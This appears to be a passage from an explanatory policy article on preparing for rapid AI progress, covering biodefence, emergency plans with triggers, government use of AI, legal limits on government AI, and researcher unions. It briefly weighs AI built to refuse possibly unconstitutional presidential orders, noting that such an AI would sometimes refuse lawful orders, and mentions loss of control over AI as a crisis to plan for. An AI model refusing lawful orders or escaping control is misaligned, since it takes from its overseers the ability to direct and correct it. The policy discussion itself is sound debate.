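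Defences against biological attack therefore have to exist beforehand. Chan and colleagues suggest paying for better medical countermeasures. Forethought also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, building systems that detect new diseases, and installing ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air. These measures are expensive, but they would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are justified even without an intelligence explosion.

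Emergency plans would cost less. Chan and colleagues want governments to have them for sudden job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. CSET calls such plans "low-regret". A plan also needs a trigger for when to use it. Forethought's example is the point at which AI has automated half of the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figures for August show that this trigger could be hard to apply. Claude had passed that point if work done under close direction counts, but not if only the work it led counts. Governments would have to define the trigger in advance and choose who measures it.

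Officials also need to be able to use AI. According to Forethought, civil servants in the United States and Britain who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the best public models. Changing the rules and training staff would help even if AI progress slowed, but it would also create new risks because officials might rely on advice they can't check.

Checks on power are hard to improvise in a crisis. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and officials to obey, and they can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might obey whoever controlled them. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law, publishing the principles that govern its behaviour, and giving citizens and other branches of government AI tools to detect abuses. Forethought wants developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if a president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, including how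 sure the AI must be that it is unconstitutional before refusing.

The main drawback is that an AI would sometimes refuse a lawful order. That could be dangerous in a war, so the rules need testing on realistic cases. But governments are already starting to use AI, and safeguards against its misuse would be worth having even if AI progress continued at today's pace. They are also easier to agree on before anyone knows which politicians or companies would lose power because of them.

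AI researchers have their own leverage for now. Forethought suggests that they could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that break agreed limits. They would lose almost nothing by doing this if no intelligence explosion came, but it would work only if enough of them joined. They would have to organise soon, because a strike would do little harm to a company whose AI can do their jobs.
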